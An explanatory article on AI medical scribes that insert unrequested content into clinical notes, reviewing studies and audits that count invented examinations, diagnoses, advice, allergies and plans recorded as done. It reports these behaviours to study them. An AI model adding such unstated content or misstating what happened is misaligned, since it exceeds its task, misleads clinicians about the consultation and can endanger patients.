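# Unrequested Additions by AI Scribes and Summarisers

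## What is a faithful task, and what counts as adding to it?

An AI scribe, also called an ambient or digital scribe, is software that records a medical consultation and drafts the clinical note, the account of the visit that goes into the patient's file. This is a faithful task, meaning that the output should contain only what its source contains. The source is the recording, transcript or document that the output should represent. Summarising a report and writing up a meeting are also faithful tasks. Language models now do much of this work, and they often insert content that the source does not state, such as a diagnosis the doctor never made or an examination that never took place. Such content is called an addition. The opposite fault, leaving out relevant content from the source, is called an omission.

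The standard for scribes predates AI, because human scribes took notes for American doctors first. *Scribe FAQ*, a guide from the American College of Emergency Physicians (ACEP) last updated in 2021, collects the rules that Medicare's payment contractors set for them. One contractor describes the scribe as a "living recorder" of the physician's words and actions. Another states that the scribe "neither acts independently nor functions as a clinician". ACEP makes an exception that lets a scribe take the patient's history and go through a checklist of symptoms alone, but the scribe still only gathers facts and leaves the conclusions to the doctor.

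AI scribes are now common in American hospitals. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed a national survey of 2,203 hospitals and found that 73% used AI to document consultations in 2025, the most common use of AI in the survey. But clinicians who have a scribe don't always use it. One academic health system gave more than 2,400 clinicians access in January 2025, and by the end of March 20.1% of visit notes drew on the scribe, according to *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* (2026). In the American Medical Association's *Physician AI Sentiment Report*, 28% of physicians reported in 2026 that they used AI for billing codes, charts or visit notes. Britain started later. Of 1,003 general practitioners surveyed for *Ambient AI in primary care* in August 2025, 14% used a scribe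 and another 39% intended to adopt one soon.

### From conversation to signed note

Most commercial scribes are closed products, but Berta, from the University of Alberta, is open-source. *Berta, an Open-Source, Modular AI Scribe for Clinical Documentation* (Vaid, Weldon and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The clinician opens a session in a web browser and records the visit. A speech recogniser turns the audio into a transcript. A large language model (a neural network trained to predict the next word of a text) then drafts a note from the transcript and a template, which outlines the type of note the clinician wants, such as a full visit note or a handover to a colleague. The clinician reads the draft, edits it and pastes it into the patient's electronic record.

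A sister version of Berta runs in Alberta's public health system. In a nine-month pilot, 197 emergency physicians used it, and 42% customised at least one template. About 2,000 users had registered by the end of September 2026.

*For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review written for dentists, describes the same sequence, but adds that in some products the language model may also draw on the patient's existing record. This means we have to know what sources a scribe had before we can classify a line as an addition. If a note says the patient is 52 when nobody mentioned her age, that is an addition if the scribe had only the audio, but not if it took her age from the record.

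The two machine steps also require different things: transcription, as O'Kane and colleagues put it, is a matter of fidelity to what people said, while writing the record takes judgement about what is clinically relevant, how to arrange it and what to leave out. Speech recognisers occasionally insert words that nobody spoke, and in a design like Berta's the language model has only the transcript to work from, but most of the research concerns additions made when the model writes the note. A faithful note has to leave out small talk, and it may properly turn "I felt sick" into "nausea", so it can't simply repeat the transcript. A paraphrase is not an addition as long as it means no more than the speaker's own words did.

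The clinician's signature then turns the draft into a record. US Medicare guidance dated July 2025 requires a signature to authenticate any entry AI has transcribed, according to LeadingAge's *CMS Clarifies Medicare Signature Requirements*. Under the Medicare rule that ACEP quotes, the signature means the clinician affirms the note as an adequate account of the care. Once the note is signed, anything the software added and the clinician left in becomes the clinician's own statement.

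### The SOAP note

Many templates follow the SOAP note, which has four parts: Subjective, Objective, Assessment and Plan. StatPearls (2024), an online medical reference, credits the format to the physician Larry Weed.

The Subjective section records what the patient reports. The Objective section records what the clinician observes or measures, such as vital signs, examination findings and test results. In StatPearls' example, "stomach pain" is a symptom and goes under Subjective, while "abdominal tenderness to palpation" is a sign and goes under Objective, because the clinician finds it by pressing the abdomen. The Assessment section uses both to arrive at a diagnosis, often with alternatives listed in order of likelihood. The Plan section sets out further tests, treatment, referrals and advice.

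The Assessment section of a note calls for the most judgement, since it contains nothing else. The Plan section comes next, since it is a list of decisions. A doctor who writes the note makes these judgements and decisions herself, but a scribe can only report the ones she states. If she doesn't voice a diagnosis, the scribe has none to report under Assessment, even though the heading calls for one.

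The Objective section needs less judgement, but a recording captures an examination only if someone describes it aloud. Dina Capalongo, a primary care doctor in Pennsylvania, explains in KFF Health News' *Doctors Increasingly See AI Scribes in a Positive Light. But Hiccups Persist* that she now has to speak her findings for the scribe. When she listens to the artery in a patient's neck, she might say that she hears no murmur. If she said nothing, the finding would not be in the recording. Even the Subjective section can call for facts that the recording lacks, because by convention it opens with the patient's age and sex, which doctor and patient have little reason to mention.

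### A telephone call and its draft note

The following consultation is invented. A general practitioner telephones a patient, Ms Hart, who has asked for advice about headaches.

1. Ms Hart says that she has had headaches for three weeks, two or three a week, always on the left side.
2. The doctor asks what she does when one comes on. She goes to bed with the curtains shut, she says, and it has usually gone by morning.
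3. The doctor asks whether she has felt sick or had trouble with her eyesight. She has felt sick once or twice; her eyesight has been fine.
4. The doctor asks about medicines. She takes two 200 mg ibuprofen tablets when a headache starts, and nothing else.
5. The doctor says that it is too early to tell what is causing the headaches.
6. The doctor would like her to come in next week for a blood test and a blood pressure check. Reception will ring with a time.
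7. Until then, the doctor asks her to keep a diary of the headaches.
8. The doctor tells her to call at once if a headache is sudden and severe. She agrees.

Suppose that a scribe with access to nothing but the call produces this draft:

> Subjective: Left-sided headaches for three weeks, two or three a week, usually gone by morning. Occasional nausea. No visual disturbance. Sensitive to light during attacks. Takes ibuprofen 400 mg when a headache starts; no other medicines.
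>
> Objective: Neurological examination normal.
>
> Assessment: Migraine.
>
> Plan: Blood test taken. Blood pressure check next week. Headache diary. Advised to cut down on caffeine. To call at once if a headache is sudden and severe.

Much of this is sound. Two 200 mg tablets make 400 mg, and "no visual disturbance" is a fair way to say that eyesight has been fine. But five entries go beyond what was said in the call.

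| Entry in the draft | Kind of addition | What happened in the call |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive to light during attacks | Inference | She shuts the curtains; nobody mentions light |
| Neurological examination normal | Fabrication | No examination took place, and none could have by telephone |
| Migraine | Overreach: a diagnosis | The doctor declines to name a cause |
| Advised to cut down on caffeine | Overreach: a recommendation | Nobody mentions caffeine |
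| Blood test taken | Hardening | The doctor wants a blood test next week |

An inference is an addition that the source makes likely but does not state. A fabrication has no basis in the source. Hardening turns a plan, an option or a possibility into something done or definite. Overreach concerns whose judgement the entry contains, regardless of how well the source supports it. "Migraine" is also an inference, since the symptoms point that way, and the caffeine advice is also a fabrication. Both are overreach, even if the doctor agrees with them, because it is the doctor's job to decide what is wrong with Ms Hart and what she should do about it.

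Commercial scribes make these kinds of errors. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them on 142 consultations, some recorded and some written for the study. In one telephone consultation, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not, yet the note contained an examination section describing the rash. Another note recorded a heart tracing as performed in clinic that day, when the patient had yet to arrange it with reception. A choice between two antibiotics was recorded as two issued prescriptions. Where a patient's name was inaudible, one scribe wrote "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug. For added recommendations, KFF Health News gives the example of a note with a referral to a neurologist that the doctor may never have mentioned.

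Published studies do not always define additions in the same way. Fox and colleagues use a four-class scheme from earlier work on patient safety: omission, addition, wrong output, and irrelevant or misplaced text. They count as wrong output both plans recorded as already carried out and invented dates, as when a patient's "yesterday" becomes a specific day in August. Their count of additions is therefore smaller than a count of everything the source does not state, and anyone comparing it with another study's figure has to allow for that.

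### Truth, support and permission

Arguments about additions tend to run three questions together. Is the added content true? Does the source support it? Did anyone ask for it?

Suppose that Ms Hart comes in the following week and the doctor diagnoses migraine. The draft's Assessment was then correct about her condition, but it was still wrong as a record of the call, because the doctor had considered the same symptoms that day and decided not to make a diagnosis. A colleague who opened the file in between would have thought the diagnosis was settled, and might have prescribed based on it. So an addition can exceed the task and do harm even when it is true.

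A note can also contain a true statement that the recording doesn't support. Suppose that at an in-person visit the doctor silently presses the patient's abdomen and finds nothing wrong. If the draft says "abdomen soft, non-tender", it is correct, but a reviewer who has only the transcript can't tell this from an examination the software made up. If Ms Hart has misremembered the strength of her tablets, the 400 mg in her note is false but still faithful, because the error came from the source and the scribe added nothing.

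Whether anyone requested the content depends on the instructions, which reviewers of finished notes may never see. Adding "migraine" is overreach if the doctor's template is limited to the doctor's own conclusions, but not if it includes the line "suggest possible diagnoses". In the second case, the remaining concern is whether the note marks the diagnosis as the software's suggestion. In the Alberta pilot, 42% of the physicians had customised a template, so two users of the same product may have given it rather different instructions.

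Human scribes also raised the worry about permission. ACEP reports that payers dislike the use of trainee doctors as scribes, because trainees can evaluate the patient themselves, and a later reader struggles to tell what they recorded from what they concluded. Readers of notes written by a language model that has learned a lot of medicine face much the same difficulty. People disagree about how much unstated inference a good note may contain. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues, 2026), written for Augnito, a company that sells AI scribes, argues that note-writing is interpretation to begin with.

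### Why "hallucination" is too coarse a word

For *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), Maynez, Narayan and colleagues had three annotators read five one-sentence summaries of each of 500 BBC news articles, four written by machines and one by the BBC's journalists. The annotators marked every stretch of text that the article did not support. Maynez and colleagues called such text a hallucination and distinguished two kinds. An intrinsic hallucination misuses material from the document. For example, one system described Sadiq Khan as a former mayor of London, when the article described him only as a likely candidate. An extrinsic hallucination adds material that is not in the document, as when another system gave the politician Zac Goldsmith the first name Nigel.

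Later writers often shorten this distinction to contradicting the source versus adding to it. The shorthand is useful but slightly inaccurate, because the 2020 definition of an intrinsic error also covers claims that the document merely fails to confirm. In Ms Hart's note, the normal neurological examination is an extrinsic error. "Blood test taken" is intrinsic, because the blood test comes from the call but the draft misstates its status. Both are additions, so the distinction does not separate additions from other errors.

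Maynez and colleagues also saw that unsupported text can be true. A BBC article on the London mayoral race did not give the year of the election, but the journalist's summary and one machine's summary both correctly gave it as 2016. They called this a factual hallucination. It was rare in the systems of the time, where over 90% of extrinsic hallucinations were wrong. Annotators also found outside material in 73.1% of the journalists' summaries, which were introductions written by people who knew more than the article contained. Maynez and colleagues concluded that additions are acceptable if they are factually right and make a summary better, and the *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) likewise allowed that correct outside information could improve a summary. That seems reasonable for news readers, but readers of a clinical note treat each line as evidence of what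 took place in the consultation, so even a correct guess misleads them about that.

Newer models have shifted the problem towards plausible guesses. In *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization*, Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad (2024) studied summaries of everyday conversations by two language models, GPT-4 and Alpaca-13B. In one conversation, Greg and Betsy argue over who will collect Johnny from kindergarten. GPT-4's summary calls Johnny "their son", which is very likely right, though neither of them says it. Ferracane and colleagues called this pattern circumstantial inference. It made up roughly 38% of the errors in the two models' summaries, compared with 1% for BART, an older summariser. They add that the stakes depend on the setting, since inferring diabetes from a patient's talk of blood sugar matters more than inferring a family tie. Ferracane's annotators counted such inferences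 as inconsistencies, whereas the 2020 definition did not count anything a reader could infer from the document as a hallucination.

"Hallucination" has no fixed meaning, so whether "Migraine" in Ms Hart's note counts as one depends on the definition. KFF Health News uses the word for false, sometimes fabricated information, which excludes the entry if she does have migraine. O'Kane and colleagues use it for information that is not present in the source, which includes the entry. Vachhani and colleagues accept a diagnosis that a trained clinician would reasonably draw from the symptoms, whether or not the doctor named it, so a reviewer who follows them could accept "Migraine". None of the three definitions depends on whether the diagnosis was the scribe's to make.

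## What do AI medical scribes add to notes, and how often?

Published figures range from one sentence in seventy to nearly half of the products tested. They differ so much partly because some studies count sentences, while others count notes, products, or clinicians who remember seeing invented content. The most detailed count is Fox and colleagues' August 2026 census of three commercial scribes, which they call A, B and C and decline to name.

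### How the census worked

Fox and colleagues tested all three products on the same 142 consultations. Fifty-seven were recordings of British clinicians talking to actors, and 45 were simulated American outpatient visits. The team wrote the other 40 itself and planted details that scribes tend to get wrong in 30 of them. It replayed the audio to Scribes B and C and gave Scribe A the transcript. Scribe A generated two notes per consultation, one from each of two templates. In total, there were 565 notes. None of the products had access to a patient record.

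Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 then compared every note with its transcript twelve times. Eleven passes each covered one known type of failure, such as a wrong dose or an examination that nobody performed, and the twelfth covered anything else. The model flagged 13,678 suspected errors, then discarded more than half as unimportant, which left 5,898.

Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then each checked every suspected error against the full note and transcript, with instructions to refute it if doing so was at all defensible. An error counted if both models upheld it, and a third model decided when they disagreed. This left 618 findings, about one in ten of the suspected errors.

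At least one of those findings appeared in 177 of the 565 notes, or 31.3% (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%), and the most in any one note was 18. Several passes could report the same mistake, so Fox and colleagues estimate that the 618 findings represent about 265 distinct errors, or roughly one for every two notes.

Two clinicians checked samples of the findings without knowing what the panel had decided. A physician who is also an author of the study upheld 20 of 21, and a clinician with no part in the study upheld 12 of 12. The samples also included 13 suspected errors that the panel had rated important but rejected, and the clinicians judged all 13 to be genuine. The panel may have rejected many real errors, in which case 31.3% is too low, or clinicians may tend to agree with whatever someone flags for them, in which case the checks are weak evidence. Fox and colleagues can't rule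 out the second explanation. The first is probably at least partly right, because the panel was told to reject anything arguable, and a more lenient instruction raised the count severalfold in a separate experiment.

The rate also depends on the consultations. It was 43.4% for the British recordings, 28.3% for the American ones, 18.3% for the team's scripts with planted traps and 13.5% for its other scripts, so the team's own material lowered the overall rate. By product, the rate was 21.3% for Scribe A, 40.4% for B and 42.3% for C, but this is not a fair ranking because Scribe A worked from a clean transcript and the other two from audio. The overall rate of 31.3% applies to this mix of products and consultations, not to scribes in general.

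The authors sell tools for evaluating AI output, so they have a commercial interest in showing that scribes need checking. They used none of their own products in the census, and they published the findings, prompts and code. They did not publish the notes, because the scribes' terms of service restrict publication, so outsiders can repeat the method but can't check the figures for each product.

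### What the three scribes added

Wrong output made up 33.5% of the findings, additions 29.3%, omissions 23.1%, and irrelevant or misplaced text 7.4%. The sorting software could not place the remaining 6.6%. Additions have a much larger share here than in earlier work. In the audits that Fox and colleagues compare with their own, omissions made up 54% to 86% of errors, and additions made up 4% to 11% where the audit counted them separately. Part of the gap comes from the panel, which upheld 24.6% of suspected fabrications but only 6.1% of suspected omissions. It is easier to show that a statement has no basis in a transcript than that a missing fact belonged in the note.

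Fox and colleagues also grouped the findings into 17 clusters by the similarity of their descriptions. Ten of these consist mainly of content that is not stated in the source. A finding counts as critical if the error could plausibly change what a clinician does or put the patient at risk.

| What the notes contained | Class in the census | Findings | Consultations | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
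| An invented name or sex | Addition | 93 | 34 | 79 |
| A calendar date where the patient said something like "yesterday" | Wrong output | 44 | 17 | 12 |
| A physical examination in a remote consultation | Addition | 42 | 10 | 42 |
| A planned test recorded as done | Wrong output | 32 | 11 | 30 |
| An invented or altered detail of a symptom | Addition | 28 | 12 | 19 |
| A calendar year for a vague date of onset | Wrong output | 21 | 2 | 2 |
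| Counselling that never happened, or a denial of symptoms nobody asked about | Addition | 20 | 8 | 15 |
| Options recorded as prescriptions or orders | Wrong output | 14 | 4 | 14 |
| Unmeasured or garbled values entered as vital signs | Addition | 13 | 4 | 11 |
| A withdrawn treatment recorded as given | Not placed | 11 | 1 | 11 |

Together these clusters hold 318 findings, about half of the total. That share is a better guide than 29.3% to how much of the problem is unrequested content. It is still rough, because each cluster was classified as a whole and some of its findings may be errors of another kind.

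The clearest fabrications are examinations that never took place. In ten consultations, the transcript shows that nobody examined the patient, yet Scribe B or Scribe C recorded what the patient had said as examination findings. The 42 findings represent about 13 distinct errors. Fox and colleagues don't know how many of the 142 consultations were remote, so they can't say how often a telephone call leads to an invented examination. Vital signs had a similar problem. One patient had taken a temperature at home, and the note listed it among the observed measurements, as 13.7°C instead of 37°C.

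Invented counselling is harder to notice because it looks like good practice. In one consultation, the clinician asked whether a previous doctor had discussed the risks of aspirin, but the note recorded that the patient had been counselled on those risks during the visit. Other notes recorded that patients had denied symptoms nobody had asked them about.

The planned tests and the unchosen options are examples of hardening. These two clusters contain 46 findings, 44 of them critical, and all three products contributed. The withdrawn treatment is more unusual. A clinician proposed a thumb spica, a splint that keeps the thumb still, then immediately changed their mind and chose a wrist brace. Scribe A's note said "Thumb spica applied". The scribe did not invent the splint, since it was mentioned in the recording, but it recorded a treatment the clinician had rejected. All 11 findings come from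 this one consultation and amount to about two distinct errors, so they show that this can happen but do not show how often. Fox and colleagues think that the census understates hardening more than other faults, because the panel upheld only 4.5% of the suspected cases.

Invented identity is the largest of the ten clusters, with about 49 distinct errors. A patient who gave his name as John Smith was recorded as "a 32-year-old woman". But this cluster probably overstates the problem in real clinics, where the patient's record often supplies the name and sex. A scribe in a clinic also has the date, so it can correctly work out which day "yesterday" was. Excluding invented identities lowers the share of notes with at least one finding from 31.3% to 27.3%, and excluding invented dates as well lowers it to 24.8%.

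The underlying fault is that the products filled gaps with specific details instead of leaving them blank or marking them as unknown, and a patient record would not fix that. This can be dangerous when the missing detail is more important than a name. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible on the recording, and Scribe B's note recorded an allergy to aspirin. Aspirin is a standard emergency treatment for a suspected heart attack, and a doctor who believed the note might withhold it. The census puts this case in its largest cluster, 111 findings about allergies and medicines, which it labels as omissions although some are inventions.

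In 31 consultations, at least two of the scribes independently made the same type of mistake, so these faults are not confined to one product.

### Diagnoses and recommendations

None of the 17 clusters covers invented diagnoses like the "Migraine" in Ms Hart's note. The only cluster about diagnoses covers omissions, because Scribe A often left out a diagnosis that the clinician had stated. This cluster contains 53 findings from 22 consultations, or about 32 distinct errors. In one case, the clinician told the patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, and the note included the resulting advice but not the diagnosis. The omissions occurred with both of Scribe A's templates, so they probably come from the way the product lays out its notes.

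This is some evidence that scribes rarely make up a diagnosis outright. But the census method made such additions hard to find. A cluster needed at least ten findings, so a handful of invented diagnoses would not have formed one, and 55 findings belong to no cluster. None of the eleven targeted passes looked specifically for diagnoses.

The panel's instructions matter more, because they listed "justified clinical inference" among the grounds for rejecting a suspected error. The panel could have accepted Ms Hart's "Migraine" on that ground, even though her doctor had declined to name a cause. The better a scribe guesses, the less likely the census is to count the guess, so it may undercount overreach, especially diagnostic overreach.

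The panel was lenient, rejecting at least two candidate errors that the independent clinician judged to be genuine. In one, the note listed current medicines as confirmed, based on the clinician's speculation and an ambiguous "yes" from the patient. In another, the clinician had explained what a meningitis rash looks like, and the note read as though the patient had one.

The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes tests in which unrequested additions were more obvious. To select approved vendors of scribes for doctors, Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, sent every bidder the same two simulated recordings. Medical professionals from two Ontario health bodies then assessed the notes. Nine of the 20 approved products had invented information or added suggestions to the treatment plan. The additions included a referral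 for therapy and blood tests, neither of which anyone had mentioned in the recordings. Some notes also stated that there were "no masses found", or that the patient had anxiety, when nobody had discussed either.

Other errors were more widespread. Twelve of the 20 products recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed, and 17 missed key details of the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests.

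Nine out of 20 is a share of products, not of notes. If each bidder sent one note per recording, at least nine of the 40 notes contained an invention. Bidders produced their notes offline and signed a statement that they had not edited them, but as the Auditor General of Ontario points out, a vendor could have processed each recording several times and submitted the best result. Accuracy counted for only 4% of the total score, with no minimum required, and the approved products averaged 12 out of 20 points for it.

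In Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026), the Toronto consultant Will Falk objects that the tests are out of date. He says it "is not news" that scribes from 2024 hallucinated, and that better systems have appeared since. He adds that the audit examined how the province bought the scribes, not how doctors use them now, and that every serious deployment assumes a clinician will review the draft. These are good reasons not to treat nine in 20 as today's rate. But Falk accepts that scribes "probably still do" hallucinate, and a clinician's review does not change what the software puts in the draft.

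Clinicians who use scribes with real patients have reported similar overreach. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* (Memon, Brand and colleagues, 2026) describes a 16-week trial in the outpatient clinics of Gold Coast, an Australian hospital service. One doctor complained that the scribe "jumped to conclusions that were not my own". Memon and colleagues describe a tendency towards particular diagnoses and their typical features. This is a subtler fault than inventing a disease, because a scribe can favour a diagnosis by giving more weight to the symptoms that fit it. Another doctor said that after a visit covering several problems, the scribe had emphasised the minor ones.

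That trial took place in 2024. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, Meijer and de Jong (2026) describe a newer example from a scribe built into the record system at their Amsterdam hospital. After a patient told a cardiologist about a history of cancer, the draft note included the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy", although cancer treatment was outside the cardiologist's scope. The scribe could read the patient's record, so access to a record does not stop a scribe from adding unrequested advice, even if it prevents invented names. Meijer and de Jong report one such case and give no rate.

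The evidence on diagnoses is mixed. A comparison in *JAMA Psychiatry* found that scribe notes contained more symptoms but fewer diagnoses of depression. Scribe A also dropped diagnoses. Both findings suggest that a scribe may record the conversation in detail and still leave out the diagnosis. None of these studies measures how often scribes add a diagnosis that the doctor did not make.

### One sentence in seventy

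The lowest rate comes from Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They had GPT-4 write notes from transcripts of 25 mock consultations, using 18 different set-ups, which gave 450 notes containing 12,999 sentences. The transcripts came from the same British collection that Fox and colleagues later used. Two doctors from a group of 50 compared each note with its transcript, sentence by sentence, and a senior clinician settled disagreements.

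The doctors found 191 sentences (1.47%) that the transcript did not support. They classed 84 of these (44%) as major errors, which could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. Major errors were most common in the Plan section, where a colleague may read them as instructions.

Asgari and colleagues divided the unsupported sentences into four types:

- Fabrications, which had no basis in the transcript, made up 43%.
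- Negations, which denied a clinically relevant fact, made up 30%.
- Contextual errors, which mixed unrelated topics, made up 17%.
- Causal errors, in which the model speculated about the cause of a condition, made up 10%.

The causal errors are similar to diagnostic overreach, and there were only 20 of them. But an invented diagnosis could also have been classed as a fabrication, so 20 is not a count of added diagnoses.

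Most of the difference between 1.47% and 31.3% comes from the unit being counted. The notes in Asgari and colleagues' study averaged about 29 sentences each, so the 191 unsupported sentences amount to roughly four for every ten notes. If each had been in a different note, 42% of the notes would have been affected. The true share must be lower, because some notes had several, but the study does not report it. The 1.47% is also an average over set-ups of very different quality, because the experiments tested which prompts worked best.

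Omissions were more common, affecting 1,712 of the 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%), but the doctors rated only 16.7% of them as major. An addition was therefore much more likely to be rated major than an omission, though omissions still accounted for more of the major errors (286, compared with 84 for additions).

All the authors worked for Tortus AI, a company whose own product supplied the first prompts they tested. The published method is careful, and the doctors who did the first round of checking were paid volunteers from outside the company, but the company's own senior clinicians made the final decision on each sentence. The figure is also old, because the model was a 2023 version of GPT-4. Studies of medical summarisation have reported hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting such studies, so this figure is at the very bottom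 of the range.

### What doctors found in their own notes

Mock consultations leave out much of what happens in a clinic. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on real visits at the University of California, Davis, where doctors assessed drafts from their own appointments. In July and August 2024, 31 doctors used a scribe for 7,545 notes and filled in a short form about 356 of them.

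The form distinguished between two kinds of unwanted content. A hallucination was inaccurate information that nobody had discussed, and 11.5% of the notes contained one. An accidental inclusion was something said in the visit that the scribe wrongly included or attributed to the wrong person, and 9.3% of the notes contained one. One note listed a spouse's anxiety medicine as the patient's. Some notes may have had both faults, so the share with at least one was between 11.5% and 20.8%. Omissions were again more common than either, at 18%.

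One draft included an instruction for the patient to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the doctor's plan. Another included advice on substance abuse that the doctor never gave, and a third recorded diabetes in a patient who did not have it. The doctors rated each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it might do if nobody corrected it. Nine of the 41 notes with hallucinations scored 4 or 5, the levels for serious or imminent risk. The false diabetes entry and the aspirin instruction both scored 4, and the advice on substance abuse scored 0.

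Unlike a reviewer working from a transcript, the doctors knew what they had examined in silence and what they had concluded, so they could tell a correct entry from a lucky guess and recognise a diagnosis that was not theirs. But they were relying on memory, typically about four hours after the visit, and had no transcript to check, so they could easily have missed an invented detail that sounded right. They had also volunteered for the pilot, and most assessed fewer than the 20 notes they were asked to. The true rate of additions was therefore probably higher than the reported rate, at least for small details.

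The most alarming percentage comes from the Australian trial, but it is a share of clinicians, not of notes. The trial gave 100 clinicians a scribe, which they used in 7,499 consultations. Of the 43 who answered a survey at the end, 47% (about 20) said they had seen hallucinations, and only a fifth of those (about four) said it happened often. The clinicians described medicines, tests and drug allergies that nobody had discussed, as well as invented weights, blood pressures, living arrangements and smoking habits. A clinician who has used a scribe dozens of times has had dozens of chances to see a hallucination, so 47% is compatible with a low rate per note.

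A second measurement from the same trial suggests the rate was low. Before the launch, the scribe ran silently in five clinics, and a senior clinician on the project team compared 18 of its notes with the transcripts. The notes averaged 4.83 on a scale from 1 to 5 for freedom from hallucination. Eighteen notes and one reviewer are too few to establish a rate, but the result fits what most survey respondents said about the frequency.

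### Notes that people wrote

Fox and colleagues had no clinician-written notes to compare with the scribes', so their census can't show whether a scribe makes the record worse. The few existing comparisons suggest that doctors' own notes also contain unsupported statements. In one experiment, Asgari and colleagues asked clinicians to write notes from the transcripts, and these contained slightly more hallucinations but fewer omissions than the model's notes. In the Gold Coast comparison, the clinicians' notes scored slightly higher than the scribe's for accuracy (4.83 against 4.67) but lower for thoroughness.

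Fox and colleagues cite another comparison, by a company that sells a scribe, in which reviewers found hallucinations in 31% of the scribe's notes and 20% of the notes that physicians wrote for the same encounters. The test was crude, because the reviewers answered a single yes-or-no question about each note. It may also be unfair to the physicians, who can correctly record findings that nobody said aloud, whereas a scribe that works from the recording alone cannot.

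## When is an unstated inference an error, and how far does the answer change the rate?

Reviewers differ on whether to count a statement as an error when nobody said it but the conversation makes it likely. That choice is part of the review standard, the rule for deciding whether a suspected error counts. In the census of three scribes, changing the standard changed the error rate more than switching from one product to another did.

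### Inference in everyday conversation

People leave out what their listener already knows. The philosopher Paul Grice described this as a rule of cooperative conversation, in which speakers say as much as the listener needs and no more. A summary for an outsider therefore has gaps to fill, and language models tend to fill them. Ferracane and colleagues studied GPT-4's guess that Johnny was the speakers' son. They named this kind of gap-filling circumstantial inference, which they define as drawing a conclusion from circumstantial but not direct evidence in the conversation.

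In another of their examples, Peyton has been asking Cameron to bring a video game. Cameron replies, "Honey, I am not having enough time to come home." The summary describes Peyton as Cameron's daughter. If that is right, both speakers already know it and had no reason to mention it. But people also call their partners "honey", and someone who reads only the summary can't tell that the model had to guess.

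Two professional fact-checkers found at least one inconsistency in about 23% of the study's GPT-4 summaries, whereas earlier research had found errors in fewer than 5% of GPT-3's summaries of news articles. Journalists write for strangers and spell out who everyone is, which may explain part of the gap.

The fact-checkers had instructions to ignore new information that was common knowledge or a logical inference. Even so, more than a third of the errors in the two language models' summaries were circumstantial inferences. Such instructions still leave each reviewer to decide which inferences are safe. Ferracane and colleagues offered no rule for medical notes, but a paper from April 2026 does.

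### A rule for clinical notes

The main example in *Beyond Literal Summarization*, a paper from the research group at Augnito, is a patient with burning pain in the upper stomach, mostly after meals and at night. He has taken ibuprofen almost every day for six months because of a bad knee. The doctor stops the ibuprofen, starts a drug that protects the stomach lining and orders a test for *H. pylori*, which the doctor describes as "a bacteria that can cause ulcers". The doctor never names a diagnosis.

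Vachhani and colleagues argue that a note on this visit should still list peptic ulcer disease as a working diagnosis, because doctors routinely write down conclusions they haven't spoken. A reviewer who demands explicit support for every line would call the entry a hallucination. They call this tendency "over literal evaluation bias", and propose sorting the claims in a note into tiers instead:

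| Tier | What the patient says, and what the note says | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Direct statement | "I have a headache"; headache | Supported |
| Paraphrase | "Pain after every meal"; postprandial pain | Supported |
| Another name for the same drug | Glucophage; metformin | Supported |
| Inference | Burning stomach pain and antacid use; likely peptic ulcer disease | Supported |
| "Speculated overreach" | No family history; family history of diabetes | Hallucinated |
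| Contradiction | Denies alcohol; an alcohol-related entry | Hallucinated |

"Speculated overreach" is Augnito's term for a fabrication, not for a judgement that belongs to the doctor.

The test of the rule used SOAP notes that a language model wrote from 100 anonymised transcripts. An LLM judge, which is a language model instructed to assess another model's output, then checked every claim in the notes. The first version of the judge had to flag any information not directly stated in the conversation. The second accepted paraphrases and any "medically reasonable inference that a trained clinician would draw". It could also look up medical terms, diagnoses and drug names, and was to label a claim a hallucination only as a last resort.

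On average, the first judge flagged 35.2% of the claims in a note and the second flagged 9.1%. Human annotators flagged 10.4%. Vachhani and colleagues conclude that most of the first judge's flags came from the design of the test rather than from errors in the notes.

### How much of the fall comes from inference?

Part of the fall came from accepting paraphrases rather than inferences. The first judge rejected "nausea without emesis" because the patient had said "vomiting", and it rejected lisinopril because the transcript used the brand name, Zestril. Those verdicts are wrong whether or not inference is allowed, since a faithful note may paraphrase. In the paper's worked example, ten claims went from rejected to accepted, and five of them were paraphrases or drug names. The ten are illustrations, so they don't show how much of the 26-point fall came from paraphrase overall. The paper doesn't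 test a judge that accepts paraphrase but rejects inference, which would have shown this.

The other five claims are inferences, and they are not equally safe. One is that any treatment for *H. pylori* should avoid penicillin. The patient had told the doctor about a penicillin allergy, and the usual treatment includes a drug of that family, so the inference is close to certain and protects him. Another is the stock phrase "alert, in no acute distress", which the second judge's rule allows when the patient's vital signs are normal. The judge approved the phrase by citing normal vital signs, but the transcript contains no vital signs, so both statements are unsupported.

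A third example is "Consider GI referral if symptoms persist", meaning referral to a stomach and bowel specialist. The doctor never suggested this. The judge accepted it because clinical guidelines recommend a referral in such cases. The advice is good, but a colleague who saw it in the Plan section would read it as this doctor's plan.

The paper is also inconsistent about tests and procedures. One of its rules requires the judge to reject any that nobody mentioned. Yet it lists an order for an HbA1c, a blood test for diabetes, among the first judge's mistaken flags, because the patient had classic symptoms. The sample note for the stomach patient includes a proposed upper endoscopy, which nobody in the conversation mentions either. Assessors testing scribes for Ontario's government counted unmentioned blood tests as inventions, though some of those might pass as standard care under Augnito's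 reasoning.

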